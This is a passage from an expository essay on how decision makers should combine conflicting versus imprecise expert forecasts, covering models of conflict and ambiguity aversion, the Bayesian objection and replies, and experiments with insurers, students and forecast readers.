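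Perhaps the commission could apply the reader's dislike of conflict and leave her to apply her own dislike of imprecision. In Situation B, it would turn the two answers into the range from 1/2 − α/4 to 1/2 + α/4. She would then shrink that range and value the bet at 1/2 − αθ/4 instead of 1/2 − α/4. With α = 0.6 and θ = 0.3, that is 0.455, far above the 0.35 she would have reached herself, because she has discounted the conflict as if it were imprecision. For anyone with some dislike of conflict, the two calculations agree in every situation only if θ = 1.

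The envelope suits even fewer people. Gajdos and Vergnaud prove that decisions based on it always match the model's choices only if α and θ are both 1. A person with those values judges every option by the worst probability that any expert considers possible.

### Other models of a disagreeing panel

In the Gajdos-Vergnaud model, the experts supply information and only the decision maker is cautious. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, whose result Gajdos and Vergnaud summarise, assume the experts are cautious too. Each expert has a set of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected utility across that set. If the decision maker also follows this maxmin rule, and accepts any comparison on which all the experts agree, then her probabilities must be weighted averages of theirs, with the weights drawn from a set of her own.

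The formula looks almost the same, but it matters whose caution the sets reflect. Two experts might both think the evidence leaves the frequency of snowy winters between 1/4 and 3/4. One is very cautious and acts on the whole range, so she values the bet at 0.25. The other acts only on 0.45 to 0.55 and values it at 0.45. A decision maker who asked what they would do, and weighted them equally, would arrive at 0.35. She would have averaged their levels of caution, and might think they disagreed about snow. To apply her own caution, the decision maker has to ask which frequencies they consider possible, not what they would choose.

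Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, ask which probabilities a group may discard when its members have different ranges. In their example, a reform would gain 30 in one state of the world and lose 70 in the other, so it breaks even if the good state has a 70% chance. Ann puts that chance at 60% to 80% and Bob at 20% to 30%. Neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo, since some of Ann's probabilities and all of Bob's are below 70%. Earlier work by Danan and colleagues allowed the group to adopt any set of probabilities between 20% and 80%, including 80% alone, which would make the reform look better than the status quo. Kurata and Nakamura rule out using 80% alone by requiring that, for every pair of probabilities with one from Ann's range and one from Bob's, the group's set contain some weighted average of the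 two.

Applied to the ski resort, this rule requires the group to keep imprecision that the experts share but allows it to remove their conflict entirely. In Situation C, both experts could hold the same probability, anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. Averaging a number with itself gives that number, so the group has to keep the whole range. In Situation B, there is only one pair of probabilities to consider, so a single average such as 1/2 is enough.

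In all of these models, when the experts unanimously rank one option above another, the decision maker must do the same. Bommier, Fabre and colleagues (2022) argue in *Disagreement Aversion* that she sometimes shouldn't. Their example is a chief executive who consults two experts about a possible project.

| | Bad state | Neutral state | Good state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on the project | −10 | 0 | +10 |
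| Expert 1's probability | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expert 2's probability | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Both experts calculate an expected return of zero, the same as for doing nothing. Under the dominance axiom, the chief executive must therefore be indifferent, whatever her α and θ. But the experts agree on the total while disagreeing about everything that goes into it. Bommier and colleagues call this spurious unanimity and compare it to a case from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler in which two gentlemen agree to a duel because each is convinced he will win.

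Their alternative is to combine the experts' probabilities separately for each level of return, each time giving more weight to the more pessimistic expert. The weights are again 0.8 and 0.2. Expert 1 is certain that the project will at least break even and Expert 2 gives that a 50% chance, which combine to 60%. Expert 1 gives a gain of 10 no chance and Expert 2 gives it a 50% chance, which combine to 10%. The chief executive therefore acts as if she faced a 40% chance of losing 10 and a 10% chance of gaining 10. Her expected return is −3, so she turns the project down.

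The decision maker sides mostly with Expert 2 about losses and mostly with Expert 1 about gains, which is odd because no opinion about which of them is right would justify doing both. Bommier and colleagues reply that when experts disagree this much, quite possibly none of them is completely right, so the truth may be worse than any of them thinks. They also show that more aversion to disagreement always leads to safer choices in their model. In the models that accept every unanimous comparison, more ambiguity aversion can lead people to save less or do less about climate change if no expert's beliefs are more pessimistic than the others' in every respect.

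The example shows the risk of reporting only each expert's final estimate. A table listing an expected return of 0 beside both names would look like perfect agreement. A reader with this kind of aversion needs each expert's probabilities for the different outcomes.

The decision maker may also need to know which experts gave which forecasts. In the dual-self model of *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, four experts form two pairs, and she gives the pair she trusts more a total weight of 0.8. Within that pair she uses the least favourable weights between 1/4 and 3/4, and within the other pair the most favourable ones. If the trusted experts say 0.2 and 0.8 while the others both say 0.5, she values a bet on the event at 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.38. If the pairs swap answers, the value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.53. A linear pool with her weights gives 0.5 in both cases.

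The same family includes a decision maker who takes the median of three experts' valuations. Suppose the experts value one plan at 0, 0 and 2, and another at 0, 2 and 0. Each plan has a median of 0, but half of each would be worth 0, 1 and 1, which has a median of 1, so she prefers to mix them. If each 2 were −2 instead, mixing would lower the median to −1, and she would avoid it. Taking the median therefore implies an attitude toward disagreement, though few people who do it have this in mind.

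### The Bayesian objection

In the simpler theory that most economists learn, none of this should matter. A *Bayesian* decision maker gives every uncertain event a single probability, including the event that a particular expert is right. Suppose she gives Expert 1 a chance *w* of being right and Expert 2 the rest. Her probability of snow, *p*, is then the linear pool of the experts' probabilities, with weights *w* and 1 − *w*. If she has to choose now and her payoff depends only on her choice and whether it snows, the experts affect her choice only through *p*. If *p* is 1/2, it makes no difference whether the experts agreed. On this view, responding to the disagreement itself is a mistake, and α and θ measure its size.

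Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, defend this view by considering more than a single choice by ambiguity-averse people. In a draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), they propose calling a choice rational if the person doesn't regret it after somebody explains its implications to her. People who judge an event less likely than one of its parts fail this test because they are embarrassed when they see the error. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people who prefer known odds in Ellsberg's problems should be embarrassed too, once they see what that preference leads to when they receive new information.

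*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) gives an example in which two experts are enough to create the difficulty. A government must choose between two policies without knowing whether the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is low, medium or high.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1's probability | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
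| Expert 2's probability | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Payoff of policy F | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Payoff of policy G | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Expert 1 is certain that policy F will succeed, but Expert 2 gives it a 1/3 chance. Both give policy G a 2/3 chance. A government that follows the more pessimistic expert on each policy chooses G.

Before the policy takes effect, scientists establish whether sensitivity is high. If it is, both policies yield 10. If it isn't, Expert 1 becomes certain that sensitivity is low, while Expert 2 puts the chance of that at 1/3. Judged by the more pessimistic expert for each policy, F now has a 1/3 chance of yielding 10 and G has none, so the government wants to switch to F. It chose G even though it could have predicted that it would not prefer G afterwards, whatever the scientists found.

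A Bayesian government doesn't have this problem. If it weights the experts equally, it initially gives each policy a 2/3 chance. Expert 1 had put the chance of "not high" at 1/3 and Expert 2 at 1, so learning that sensitivity is not high changes their weights to 1/4 and 3/4. The chance of low sensitivity is then 1/2, and the policies are still tied.

The cautious government also has a reason to refuse free information, and even to pay to avoid it. If it expects to switch, hearing the news means ending up with F, which has only a 1/3 chance on the more pessimistic view. If it doesn't hear the news, it will keep G, which has a 2/3 chance.

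The government could avoid this by sticking to its original plan, but then irrelevant past spending would influence its choice. Suppose that the 10 under high sensitivity comes from insurance, which the government can buy or decline in advance. If it buys the insurance, its best plan is G, which has a payoff under medium sensitivity. If it doesn't, it chooses between a payoff under low sensitivity, which both experts consider 1/3 likely, and one under medium sensitivity, which Expert 1 considers impossible. It therefore plans to take the payoff under low sensitivity. Once scientists have ruled out high sensitivity, the insurance is worthless and the remaining choice is the same in both cases, yet a government that keeps to its plans chooses differently depending on whether it bought the insurance. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use an urn example with this structure. They add that economics students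 resist the idea of ignoring sunk costs, but that counting them is still irrational.

They also explain why ambiguity aversion feels sensible. In everyday life, someone who offers a bet at unknown odds may have arranged them, so avoiding such bets is a good habit. People then apply the habit to experiments in which nobody can tamper with the odds. The same could be said of expert panels. If one expert might be working for the seller, the disagreement is a reason for suspicion, but a Bayesian would respond by giving that expert less weight.

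### Replies to the objection

*Economics and Philosophy* published the critique with several replies in 2009. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts that ambiguity aversion leads to refusal of information and sensitivity to sunk costs, but denies that these are irrational. Savage's theory has two appealing properties. *Dynamic consistency* means carrying out the plan that looked best at the start, and *consequentialism* means that a choice depends only on what can still happen, not on abandoned options or past costs. No theory can have both and also allow every attitude to ambiguity, so a theorist has to give up one of the three. Giving up dynamic consistency produces the refusal of information, and giving up consequentialism produces the sensitivity to sunk costs.

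Siniscalchi also interprets the refusal differently. If the government could bind itself to policy G, it would be indifferent between hearing the news and not hearing it. It avoids the news only because it has no other way to keep itself from switching. People without any ambiguity aversion also give up flexibility to bind themselves, for example when they lock up savings they expect to be tempted to spend. As for embarrassment, he thinks that if someone has considered the consequences and still isn't ashamed of her preferences, critics who would be ashamed are only reporting their own tastes.

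Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that existing theories don't show why Ellsberg's choices are rational. He suggests that a rational person facing ambiguity seeks robust choices, which hold up across the probabilities she considers possible, rather than avoiding ambiguity as such. Which choices are robust depends on the options available, so she may legitimately break the usual consistency conditions.

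Another response repairs the inconsistency by adding opinions. Bastianello and colleagues let the government combine one expert's view on whether sensitivity is high with another's view on how likely low is compared with medium. The larger set includes the opinion that sensitivity is certainly low, so the worst case for G is zero. The government therefore chooses F from the start and never has to switch. But neither expert held that opinion, since both put the chance of low sensitivity at 1/3.

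The repair can also produce absurd choices. Suppose one bet pays if sensitivity is low and another pays if it is medium or high. Both experts put the chances at 1/3 and 2/3. With the enlarged set, the worst-case chances are 1/9 and zero, so the government chooses the first bet, even though both experts consider it half as likely to pay. Bastianello and colleagues present this as a reasonable response to the extra ambiguity that the coming news creates, but it seems a lot to accept for the sake of consistency.

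In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that the Bayesian method they defend doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. For a panel, this means that a reader can use the theory to apply *w* but not to choose it. The pooled 1/2 in Situation B comes from weighting the experts equally. With 70% of the weight on the gloomier expert, it would be 0.4, and the experts' two answers give no reason to prefer either weighting.

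Pooling doesn't guarantee consistency either. The Bayesian government stayed consistent because it changed the experts' weights after the news. If it had averaged their revised opinions with equal weights, it would have given F a 2/3 chance and G a 1/3 chance, although the two had been tied. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* proves that if a fixed rule respects unanimity and gives the same result whether it pools before or after the experts update, it has to follow a single expert. A reader who gets a new average every year with the same weights can therefore contradict herself even if she isn't averse to ambiguity. To adjust the weights, she needs to know what each expert said before the news.

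The objection to ambiguity aversion is strongest when a decision maker will learn more and choose again. The examples involving new information don't apply to a single choice that nobody can revise. In that case, the argument against ambiguity aversion depends on whether one accepts Savage's axioms, so a reader is free to have either attitude. But even if Al-Najjar and Weinstein are right that every reader should be neutral toward ambiguity, a pooled estimate may not give her enough information.

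### What a neutral decision maker loses

A firm can take a precaution that costs 12, or run the risk of an accident that would cost 100. One expert puts the chance of the accident at 1% and another at 19%. The firm thinks each is equally likely to be right and wants only to minimize its expected cost. The pooled chance is 10%, so running the risk costs 10 on average, which is less than 12, and the firm goes without the precaution.

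Now suppose the firm can find out which expert is right before deciding. If the expert who said 1% is right, the firm runs the risk, at an expected cost of 1. If the expert who said 19% is right, it pays 12 for the precaution. The average cost is 6.5, 3.5 less than before, so the firm should pay up to 3.5 to settle the dispute. If both experts had said 10%, it should pay nothing. The Bayesian argument for the linear pool was about choices that must be made now, and deciding to investigate first is a different kind of choice.

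What it is worth to know who is right also depends on the cost of the precaution.

| Cost of the precaution | Expected cost if deciding now | Expected cost after learning who is right | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 18 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the precaution cost 25, the firm would go without it whichever expert was right, so their disagreement wouldn't affect its decision. Disagreement matters only if the two experts would lead the firm to different choices. An analyst who doesn't know the reader's costs can't tell whether they would, even with a standard measure of disagreement such as the variance between experts.

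Real investigations are rarely conclusive. Suppose a study identifies the right expert 80% of the time. If it favours the expert who said 19%, the pooled chance rises to 15.4% and the firm takes the precaution. If it favours the other, the chance falls to 4.6% and the firm runs the risk. The average cost is 8.3, which makes the study worth 1.7. A study that was right only 60% of the time would be worthless, because even a result favouring the higher estimate would raise the pooled chance to only 11.8%, and the firm would still run the risk.

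If both experts had said "between 1% and 19%", as in Situation C, they would have no dispute to settle. The firm would need new evidence on the risk itself, and the experts might be able to say whether such evidence exists. So even someone who dislikes neither conflict nor imprecision may have reason to respond to them differently.

An investigation may be worth less to a firm that dislikes conflict between experts. In the Gajdos-Vergnaud model, with expert estimates of 1% and 19%, running the risk costs the firm 10 + 9α. If α is above about 0.22, this exceeds the precaution's cost of 12, so the firm takes the precaution. Each expert expects an investigation to prove her right, so the firm's cost with an investigation is 1 by one expert's account and 12 by the other's. With α = 0.6, the firm gives the more pessimistic account a weight of 0.8, for a combined cost of 9.8. The investigation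 is then worth 2.2 to the firm, compared with 3.5 to a neutral one. With α = 1, the firm considers only the more pessimistic account, and the investigation is worth nothing.

### The analyst's attitude or the reader's

Gajdos and Vergnaud separate the probabilities an expert considers possible from those a decision maker acts on. Their model derives the second set from the first by shrinking and weighting. An analyst who wants to protect her readers may be tempted to do this for them. With α = 0.6, she would turn the estimates of 1% and 19% into 15.4%, and the firm that can protect itself for 12 would do so.

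But which figure is cautious depends on the reader's stakes. Suppose the accident is a flood that would ruin the firm's warehouse but fill the reservoir of a power company that is deciding how much to spend on turbines. The cautious figure for the power company is 4.6%, and using 15.4% would encourage it to overspend, so no single probability is cautious for both. A reader who doesn't realise that the analyst has already raised the figure may also add her own safety margin and end up more cautious than either of them intended.

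An adviser with one client and one decision could reasonably ask about the client's stakes and attitude toward conflicting experts and build them into the advice, but the result would be better called a recommendation than a probability. The writer of a published report usually doesn't know who will read it, and a public commission has no obvious authority to decide how much its readers should give up to avoid relying on experts who disagree.

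Al-Najjar and Weinstein could answer that a report should not accommodate an attitude they consider a mistake, and that the plain average is the proper figure for everyone. But the average also reflects an attitude, because it assumes α = 0 and equal trust in each expert. It is a sensible default, and printing it beside the individual answers does no harm. Readers who see only 10% cannot recover the two answers of 1% and 19%, whereas a neutral reader who sees both can easily calculate the average.

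## Choice experiments with conflicting and imprecise experts

Decision theory allows a reader to dislike conflict between experts more than imprecision, but it can't establish whether people do. Psychologists and economists have tested this by describing two experts to participants, who then choose a gamble, set a price or pick the experts they would rather rely on. Typically, the experts either give different exact figures or both give the range between those figures, as in Situations B and C of the ski resort example.

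Smithson (1999) reports three studies of this kind in *Conflict aversion*. People generally preferred two equally believable sources that agreed on a vague message to two that contradicted each other, even though the two pairs carried equivalent information. They also considered the conflicting sources less credible.

People showed marked conflict aversion when the outcome was good, but split almost evenly between conflict and imprecision when it was bad. They tended to prefer conflict if a bad outcome was likely or a good one unlikely, perhaps because it gave them more hope. If one doctor puts a patient's chance of complications at 70% and another at 90%, she can side with the first, but if both say "70% to 90%", neither commits to the lower figure. Fixed values of α and θ in the Gajdos-Vergnaud model can't produce these shifts in preference, because they imply the same preference between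 conflict and imprecision in all of these cases.

Smithson offers two explanations for conflict aversion. Disagreement may make people suspect that the sources are not credible or trustworthy. It also forces people to disagree with at least one source, whereas if the sources all give the same range, people can accept it and face only the uncertainty. Suspicion can't be the whole explanation, because people found conflicting sources less credible whether the outcome was good or bad, yet their preferences changed with the outcome.

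### Insurers with two advisers

Insurers use expert advice to price losses, and Smithson found no clear preference when outcomes were losses. In *Ambiguity aversion in the field of insurance* (2007), Cabantous found conflict aversion among French actuaries. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 80 insurance professionals in the United States, nearly two thirds of them actuaries.

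Each participant imagined working for a company that insures 1,000 homes in one area and would pay $100,000 for each home damaged by a severe flood, hurricane or fire. The company had asked two risk-modelling firms for the yearly chance of such damage to a home. In one version, both firms said 1%. In another, both said somewhere between 0.5% and 2%. In the third, one firm confidently said 0.5% and the other confidently said 2%. Every participant saw three cases, which together covered all three hazards and all three kinds of advice. For each case, they gave the lowest yearly premium, excluding administrative costs, that they would charge for a one-year contract and for a 20-year contract.

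| Average one-year premium | Both say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, one says 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All hazards | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

(These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high premiums.)

Across all hazards, premiums were 25% higher for the shared range than for the known risk, and 30% higher for the conflicting estimates. Just over half of participants charged more for both kinds of ambiguity than for the known risk.

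Comparing the last two columns gives only weak evidence of conflict aversion. Overall, conflict raised premiums by 4.5% compared with the shared range, and a gap at least that large would occur about 45% of the time if there were no real difference. Conflict raised premiums by 8.5% for floods and 13.9% for hurricanes, but neither increase was statistically significant. For fires, it lowered premiums by 8.3% on one-year contracts and 29.4% on 20-year contracts, and both decreases were significant (p = 0.049 and p = 0.013). With only 25 to 29 answers per case and six comparisons, the reversal for fires needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

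### How much of the extra premium is arithmetic

The 25% increase may simply reflect averaging. The linear pool of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which is 25% more than the 1% that both firms gave for the known risk. An insurer who averaged the two figures would therefore charge 25% more even with no dislike of ambiguity. Cabantous and colleagues chose 1% because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, so whether an insurer looks averse to ambiguity in this experiment depends on which pooling rule we treat as neutral.

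To check for this problem, Cabantous and colleagues subtracted the expected loss from each premium to get the insurer's margin, using the 1.25% average for both kinds of ambiguity. On one-year contracts, the mean margin was $632 for the known risk, $982 for the shared range and $948 for the conflicting estimates. Both kinds of ambiguity still raised the margin significantly.

The check contains an error. The expected loss at 1.25% is $1,250, but the accepted manuscript puts it at $1,125. The error affects the reported margins, because every median margin for the ambiguous cases equals the median premium minus $1,125. For conflict across all hazards, for example, the median premium is $1,925 and the median margin is $800. All margins for the ambiguous cases should therefore be $125 lower, which makes the means $857 for the range and $823 for conflict. Both are still above $632, but the significance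 tests need redoing. The weakest result, for conflict on 20-year contracts, was barely significant even with the wrong figure (p = 0.048 on a one-sided test).

A bigger problem, which remains after correcting the error, is that margins were compared in dollars. That makes sense if insurers add a fixed amount to the expected loss. If they add a percentage instead, a higher expected loss produces a higher margin even when they don't mind ambiguity. Most of the apparent ambiguity aversion disappears when margins are measured as a share of the expected loss. The mean margin is then 63% for the known risk, 69% for the shared range and 66% for the conflicting estimates.

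Judging by the medians, the typical insurer may well have been cautious about ambiguity, and more so about conflict, even though the average premiums show little beyond the difference in expected loss. The median premium for the known risk was $1,000, equal to the expected loss. It was $1,500 for the shared range and $1,925 for the conflicting estimates, which are 20% and 54% above the $1,250 expected loss in those cases. In the flood case with conflicting estimates, the median was $2,000, the expected loss if the more pessimistic firm is right, so at least half of the insurers who saw that case charged as if they believed that firm's estimate or a worse one.

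Even that caution need not come from a special attitude toward experts. The company insures 1,000 homes with the same unknown risk, so an error in the estimate affects every policy. Suppose that damage to each home is otherwise independent, and that the insurer considers the two conflicting estimates equally likely and all figures in the shared range equally likely.

| Advice | Expected claims per year | Standard deviation |
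|---|---|---|
| Both say 1% | 10 | 3.1 |
| Both say 0.5% to 2% | 12.5 | 5.6 |
| One says 0.5%, one says 2% | 12.5 | 8.3 |

The conflicting estimates produce the widest swings in total claims because they put all the probability at the two ends of the range. A Bayesian company that dislikes large swings would therefore charge the most when experts conflict, which would look like conflict aversion. The experiment can't separate these two motives, but a choice about a single gamble can, because a Bayesian who trusts both experts equally needs only the average probability to make that choice.

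### Doubts about the advisers' competence

Cabantous and colleagues also asked what the insurers thought of the two firms. They expected insurers to blame conflicting estimates on the firms and a shared range on the difficulty of the task. The answers about fires mostly matched this expectation.

| Advice about fires | The estimates are unusual | The firms are competent | At least one firm did not do its work very well | The task is highly difficult |
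|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 1% | 15% | 100% | 15% | 38% |
| Both say 0.5% to 2% | 48% | 79% | 17% | 69% |
| One says 0.5%, one says 2% | 72% | 60% | 44% | 68% |

The drop from 100% to 60% is more serious than it looks, because most of the other insurers chose the midpoint of the answer scale, which the analysis counts as "neutral" but which was labelled "At least one firm is not competent". More than a third of those who saw conflicting fire estimates chose it, and none of those who saw two estimates of 1% did. The insurers also blamed the difficulty of the task. They were as likely to call it highly difficult when the firms disagreed as when the firms shared a range. For floods, all 29 insurers who saw a disagreement called the task highly difficult.

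For hurricanes, slightly more insurers considered the firms competent when they disagreed (69%) than when both estimated 1% (66%), and about half found it unusual that two firms would agree on an exact figure. Cabantous and colleagues suggest that this is because hurricane estimates depend on which climate model a firm uses, while insurers have long claims records for house fires. If so, disagreement counts against experts only where readers think the evidence is good enough for them to agree. Readers who know that a field is unsettled may be more suspicious of agreement than of disagreement.

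Comparing these answers with the premiums casts doubt on the competence explanation. Conflict damaged the firms' reputation most in the fire case, which is also the only case where conflict led to lower premiums than a shared range did. Perhaps insurers who knew the record on house fires decided that the firm with the higher figure was the incompetent one, but the survey didn't ask which firm they doubted, so this is a guess. In any case, suspecting that one of two experts is wrong can make a prospect look better or worse, depending on which expert the reader suspects.

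### Experts who claim to be certain

The insurers considered only small probabilities. Two later experiments, with students in Paris and Rotterdam, also covered high probabilities and used single gambles, which avoids the complication of 1,000 policies.

The 61 students in Paris imagined a gamble in which they might lose €1,000. Two experts either agreed on the probability of the loss, agreed on a range extending ten percentage points either side of that probability, or disagreed, with each giving one end of the range. The midpoints were 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The experimenters wanted to find each student's *matching probability*, the known chance of losing €1,000 that would be just as bad as the ambiguous gamble. Asking for it directly had failed in pilot tests because many students named the midpoint. So the software offered a choice between the gamble and a sure loss, then raised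 or lowered the sure loss until the two seemed about equally bad. Similar choices with known probabilities showed how each student valued ordinary risks, and the experimenters used both sets of choices to calculate the matching probabilities.

When the experts' estimates centered on 10%, the students considered a shared range worse than a known 10% risk but preferred conflicting estimates to the known risk. The average matching probability was 19% when both experts said "0% to 20%" and 6% when one said 0% and the other 20%. The students considered the shared range as bad as a sure loss of €221, the known risk as bad as €146, and the conflicting estimates as bad as €102.

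When the estimates centred on a 90% chance of loss, the matching probability was 86% for the shared range and significantly higher for the conflicting estimates. Students therefore considered conflict worse than imprecision when the loss was likely. Smithson, by contrast, had found that people preferred conflict when a bad outcome was likely.

One explanation is that people give extra weight to an expert who claims to be certain. With these midpoints, one of the conflicting experts always said 0% or 100%. If a student's 6% was a weighted average of 0% and 20%, the certain expert had 70% of the weight. When experts give a shared range, none of them claims certainty, so none gets extra weight.

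The Rotterdam experiment, with 61 students analysed, gave this explanation only modest support. The shared ranges again had matching probabilities of 16% and 86%, and around 10% the students again considered the shared range significantly worse than conflict. But the matching probabilities for conflict no longer differed significantly from 10% and 90%. When the experts said 80% and 100%, the students put the probability of the loss at 91% on average, which would give the certain expert just 55% of the weight. Neither experiment can separate the effect of certainty from the effect of extreme probabilities, because the experts claimed certainty only when the midpoint was 10% or 90%. Testing conflicting estimates of either 5% and 25% or 0% and 60% would help.

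If readers do favour certainty, experts have a reason to overstate it. Suppose one expert believes the chance of a loss is 5% and knows her colleague will say 20%. If she reports 5% and the reader weights them equally, he arrives at 12.5%. If she says 0%, equal weights give 10%. But if her apparent certainty leads him to give her 70% of the weight, he arrives at 6%, close to the 5% she wants him to believe. Her colleague has the same reason to exaggerate in the other direction, so the panel may look more divided than it is.

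Paying experts for accuracy can discourage this, depending on the penalty. With a squared-error penalty, an expert who believes 5% but says 0% raises her expected penalty only from 0.0475 to 0.05, a small increase for so much influence. A logarithmic penalty would be infinite if she said 0% and the loss occurred. Neither penalty deters anyone if the outcome will not be known until long after the expert has been paid.

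An analyst who received estimates of 0% and 20% might publish the envelope, "0% to 20%", as the more cautious summary. If readers thought both experts had given that range, and reacted like the students in Paris, they would treat the risk as about three times as large as they would have after seeing the two separate estimates.

### When the evidence itself is unclear

In all of these experiments, the uncertainty was about a probability. Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, instead studied uncertainty in the evidence itself. Every ball in Ellsberg's urn has a definite colour, so anyone who draws enough of them learns the odds. But a medical test may be inconclusive, or two doctors may read the same result differently, and more tests of the same kind don't make those cases any clearer.

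In the first experiment, 470 adults in North America played the curator of a gallery with two collections of 20 artworks. A different pair of experts had checked each collection for forgeries. One pair might agree that exactly 10 works were genuine. Another might be unsure about some works and say that between 8 and 12 were genuine. In a third pair, one expert might say 8 and the other 12. Participants chose which collection to hang and which pair of experts to hire in future. In half of the tasks they read summaries like these, and in the other half they saw both experts' verdicts on every work.

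| Which experts to hire | With a summary | With a verdict on every work |
|---|---|---|
| The exact pair over the unsure pair | 84% | 85% |
| The exact pair over the disagreeing pair | 82% | 82% |
| The unsure pair over the disagreeing pair | 65% | 57% |

Most participants avoided uncertainty, whether the experts were unsure or disagreed with each other, and a smaller majority preferred unsure experts to disagreeing ones. That majority shrank when participants could see which works the experts disagreed about. Being told only that experts disagree seems to put readers off more than seeing the details does, which is a reason for a report to show where the experts differ as well as by how much. Participants' estimates of how many works were genuine were about equally pessimistic in both cases, so pessimism doesn't explain the preference for unsure experts.

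In the second experiment, 556 adults collected 12 forecasts from each of two weather forecasting companies. One company sometimes said that it could give no clear forecast, and the other sometimes said that its own models disagreed. The estimated odds of preferring the company with unclear forecasts were 4.4 to 1. Participants then saw the actual weather. By design, both companies had made the same number of definite forecasts and got the same number right. Even so, the odds of preferring the company with unclear forecasts rose to 6.5 to 1, and the odds of calling it the more accurate one were 6.8 to 1.

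This is the clearest sign that people can mistake disagreement for incompetence when the record shows no difference. But a single company whose models contradict each other differs somewhat from two independent experts who disagree, because a customer might reasonably expect the company to resolve the contradiction before selling her a forecast.

### Judging a panel alone or beside another

Smithson and colleagues made participants choose between experts who were unsure and experts who disagreed, so even those who barely cared had to pick. A majority therefore shows which experts people preferred, but not how strongly. Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2025), in *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, tested whether the form of the choice matters. When participants chose between a small certain sum and a larger uncertain one, it made no difference whether the uncertainty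 came from conflict or from a range. When they chose between two lotteries that differed only in that one involved conflict and the other a range, they overwhelmingly avoided the one with conflict. Dan and colleagues suggest that people reduce conflicting figures to a range when no range is shown alongside them.

This would explain some of the inconsistency in the earlier evidence. The insurers priced one case at a time and showed no significant overall conflict aversion. The participants who imagined being curators compared unsure experts directly with disagreeing ones, and most avoided the experts who disagreed.

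An experiment with real money is less consistent with these findings. Pushkarskaya, Smithson and colleagues (2015), in *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict*, analysed the choices of 32 people who played card lotteries in a brain scanner. For each deck of 100 cards, players could take $3 or try to win $10 by guessing which of three types of card they would draw. They always knew how many cards of the first type there were. For the other two types, they saw either the exact numbers, only their total, or two contradictory counts, such as "two and four" and "four and two". At the end, players drew a card for one randomly chosen lottery from each condition and collected their winnings.

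The players never had to choose between a conflicting deck and an imprecise one, but they still avoided conflict more than imprecision, judging by how often they bet on the uncertain cards. The average chance of winning on those cards was always below 50%, and some chances were as low as 3%. In contrast, Smithson found in 1999 that people prefer conflict to imprecision when a good outcome is unlikely.

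Players who disliked conflict were not especially likely to dislike imprecision, which supports using separate parameters, α and θ, for the two attitudes. But with 32 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link.

Reviews of this literature can make it look more settled than it is. Pushkarskaya and colleagues and Smithson and colleagues both cite the experiment with US insurers as having found conflict aversion, but the experiment found no significant overall difference between conflict and imprecision.

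### From imaginary experts to real decisions

Apart from the card lotteries, most of these choices were hypothetical. Real losses are hard to study because experimenters can't decently take €1,000 from a student. If they hand out money first and then take some back, many participants will feel that they won less, not that they lost. The insurers' task was also hypothetical, but it was close to their daily work, so their answers may be more realistic than a student's. Even so, an insurer who names a premium in a survey doesn't have to compete for customers with it or justify it to a regulator or manager.

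The wording may also matter. The insurers read that two confident firms had "a strong disagreement", while the firms that shared a range admitted that an exact estimate was difficult. The insurers may have doubted the disagreeing firms' competence partly because those firms seemed overconfident. Two firms that said "about 0.5%, but we could be wrong" and "about 2%, but we could be wrong" might have kept more of their reputation. Published forecasts often include that kind of uncertainty, but none of these experiments tested its effect separately.

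The experts in these experiments also have no track records and give no arguments, and participants can't ask them anything. This helps isolate people's attitude toward conflict, but outside the laboratory, someone who could pay to settle the dispute might prefer a conflicting panel to an imprecise one.

We also can't infer much about a panel of two hundred experts from experiments with two. When two estimates conflict, the reader has no majority to side with. In a large panel, some disagreement is normal, and most of the answers may lie close together. If readers react as the insurers did to hurricane estimates, they may not think less of a large panel for disagreeing, but this is a guess because the number of experts never varied in these experiments.

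The evidence shows that people do not always treat two conflicting estimates the same way as the range between them. But an analyst cannot use it to predict how much conflict aversion to expect, or even whether a particular reader will prefer conflict or imprecision. The same person may show no conflict aversion when reading one forecast and a great deal when comparing two, so an analyst who adjusts a pooled estimate for readers' dislike of conflict would have to know what other forecasts they will see.

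## Experiments on reading several forecasts at once

Readers have to work out what a panel expects before they can like or dislike its disagreement. Some experiments test this step directly by showing people two or more forecasts of the same quantity and asking for a best estimate, a range and often a rating of the forecasts. The participants in the main experiments were students or members of the public, so officials and analysts who use forecasts every day may read them differently.

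### Two experts on sea level

In one experiment, 130 students at two New York universities read about a plan to raise ports in southern California to protect them from the rising sea. Two scientists had forecast how many inches the sea would rise over the next 50 years. Each student saw three pairs of forecasts in random order and gave a best estimate, a range of likely values and a confidence rating for each pair.

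| Average answer | Both say 10 to 40 | One says 10, one says 40 | One says 10 to 25, one says 25 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate (inches) | 25.9 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Lower limit | 13.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 |
| Upper limit | 36.6 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
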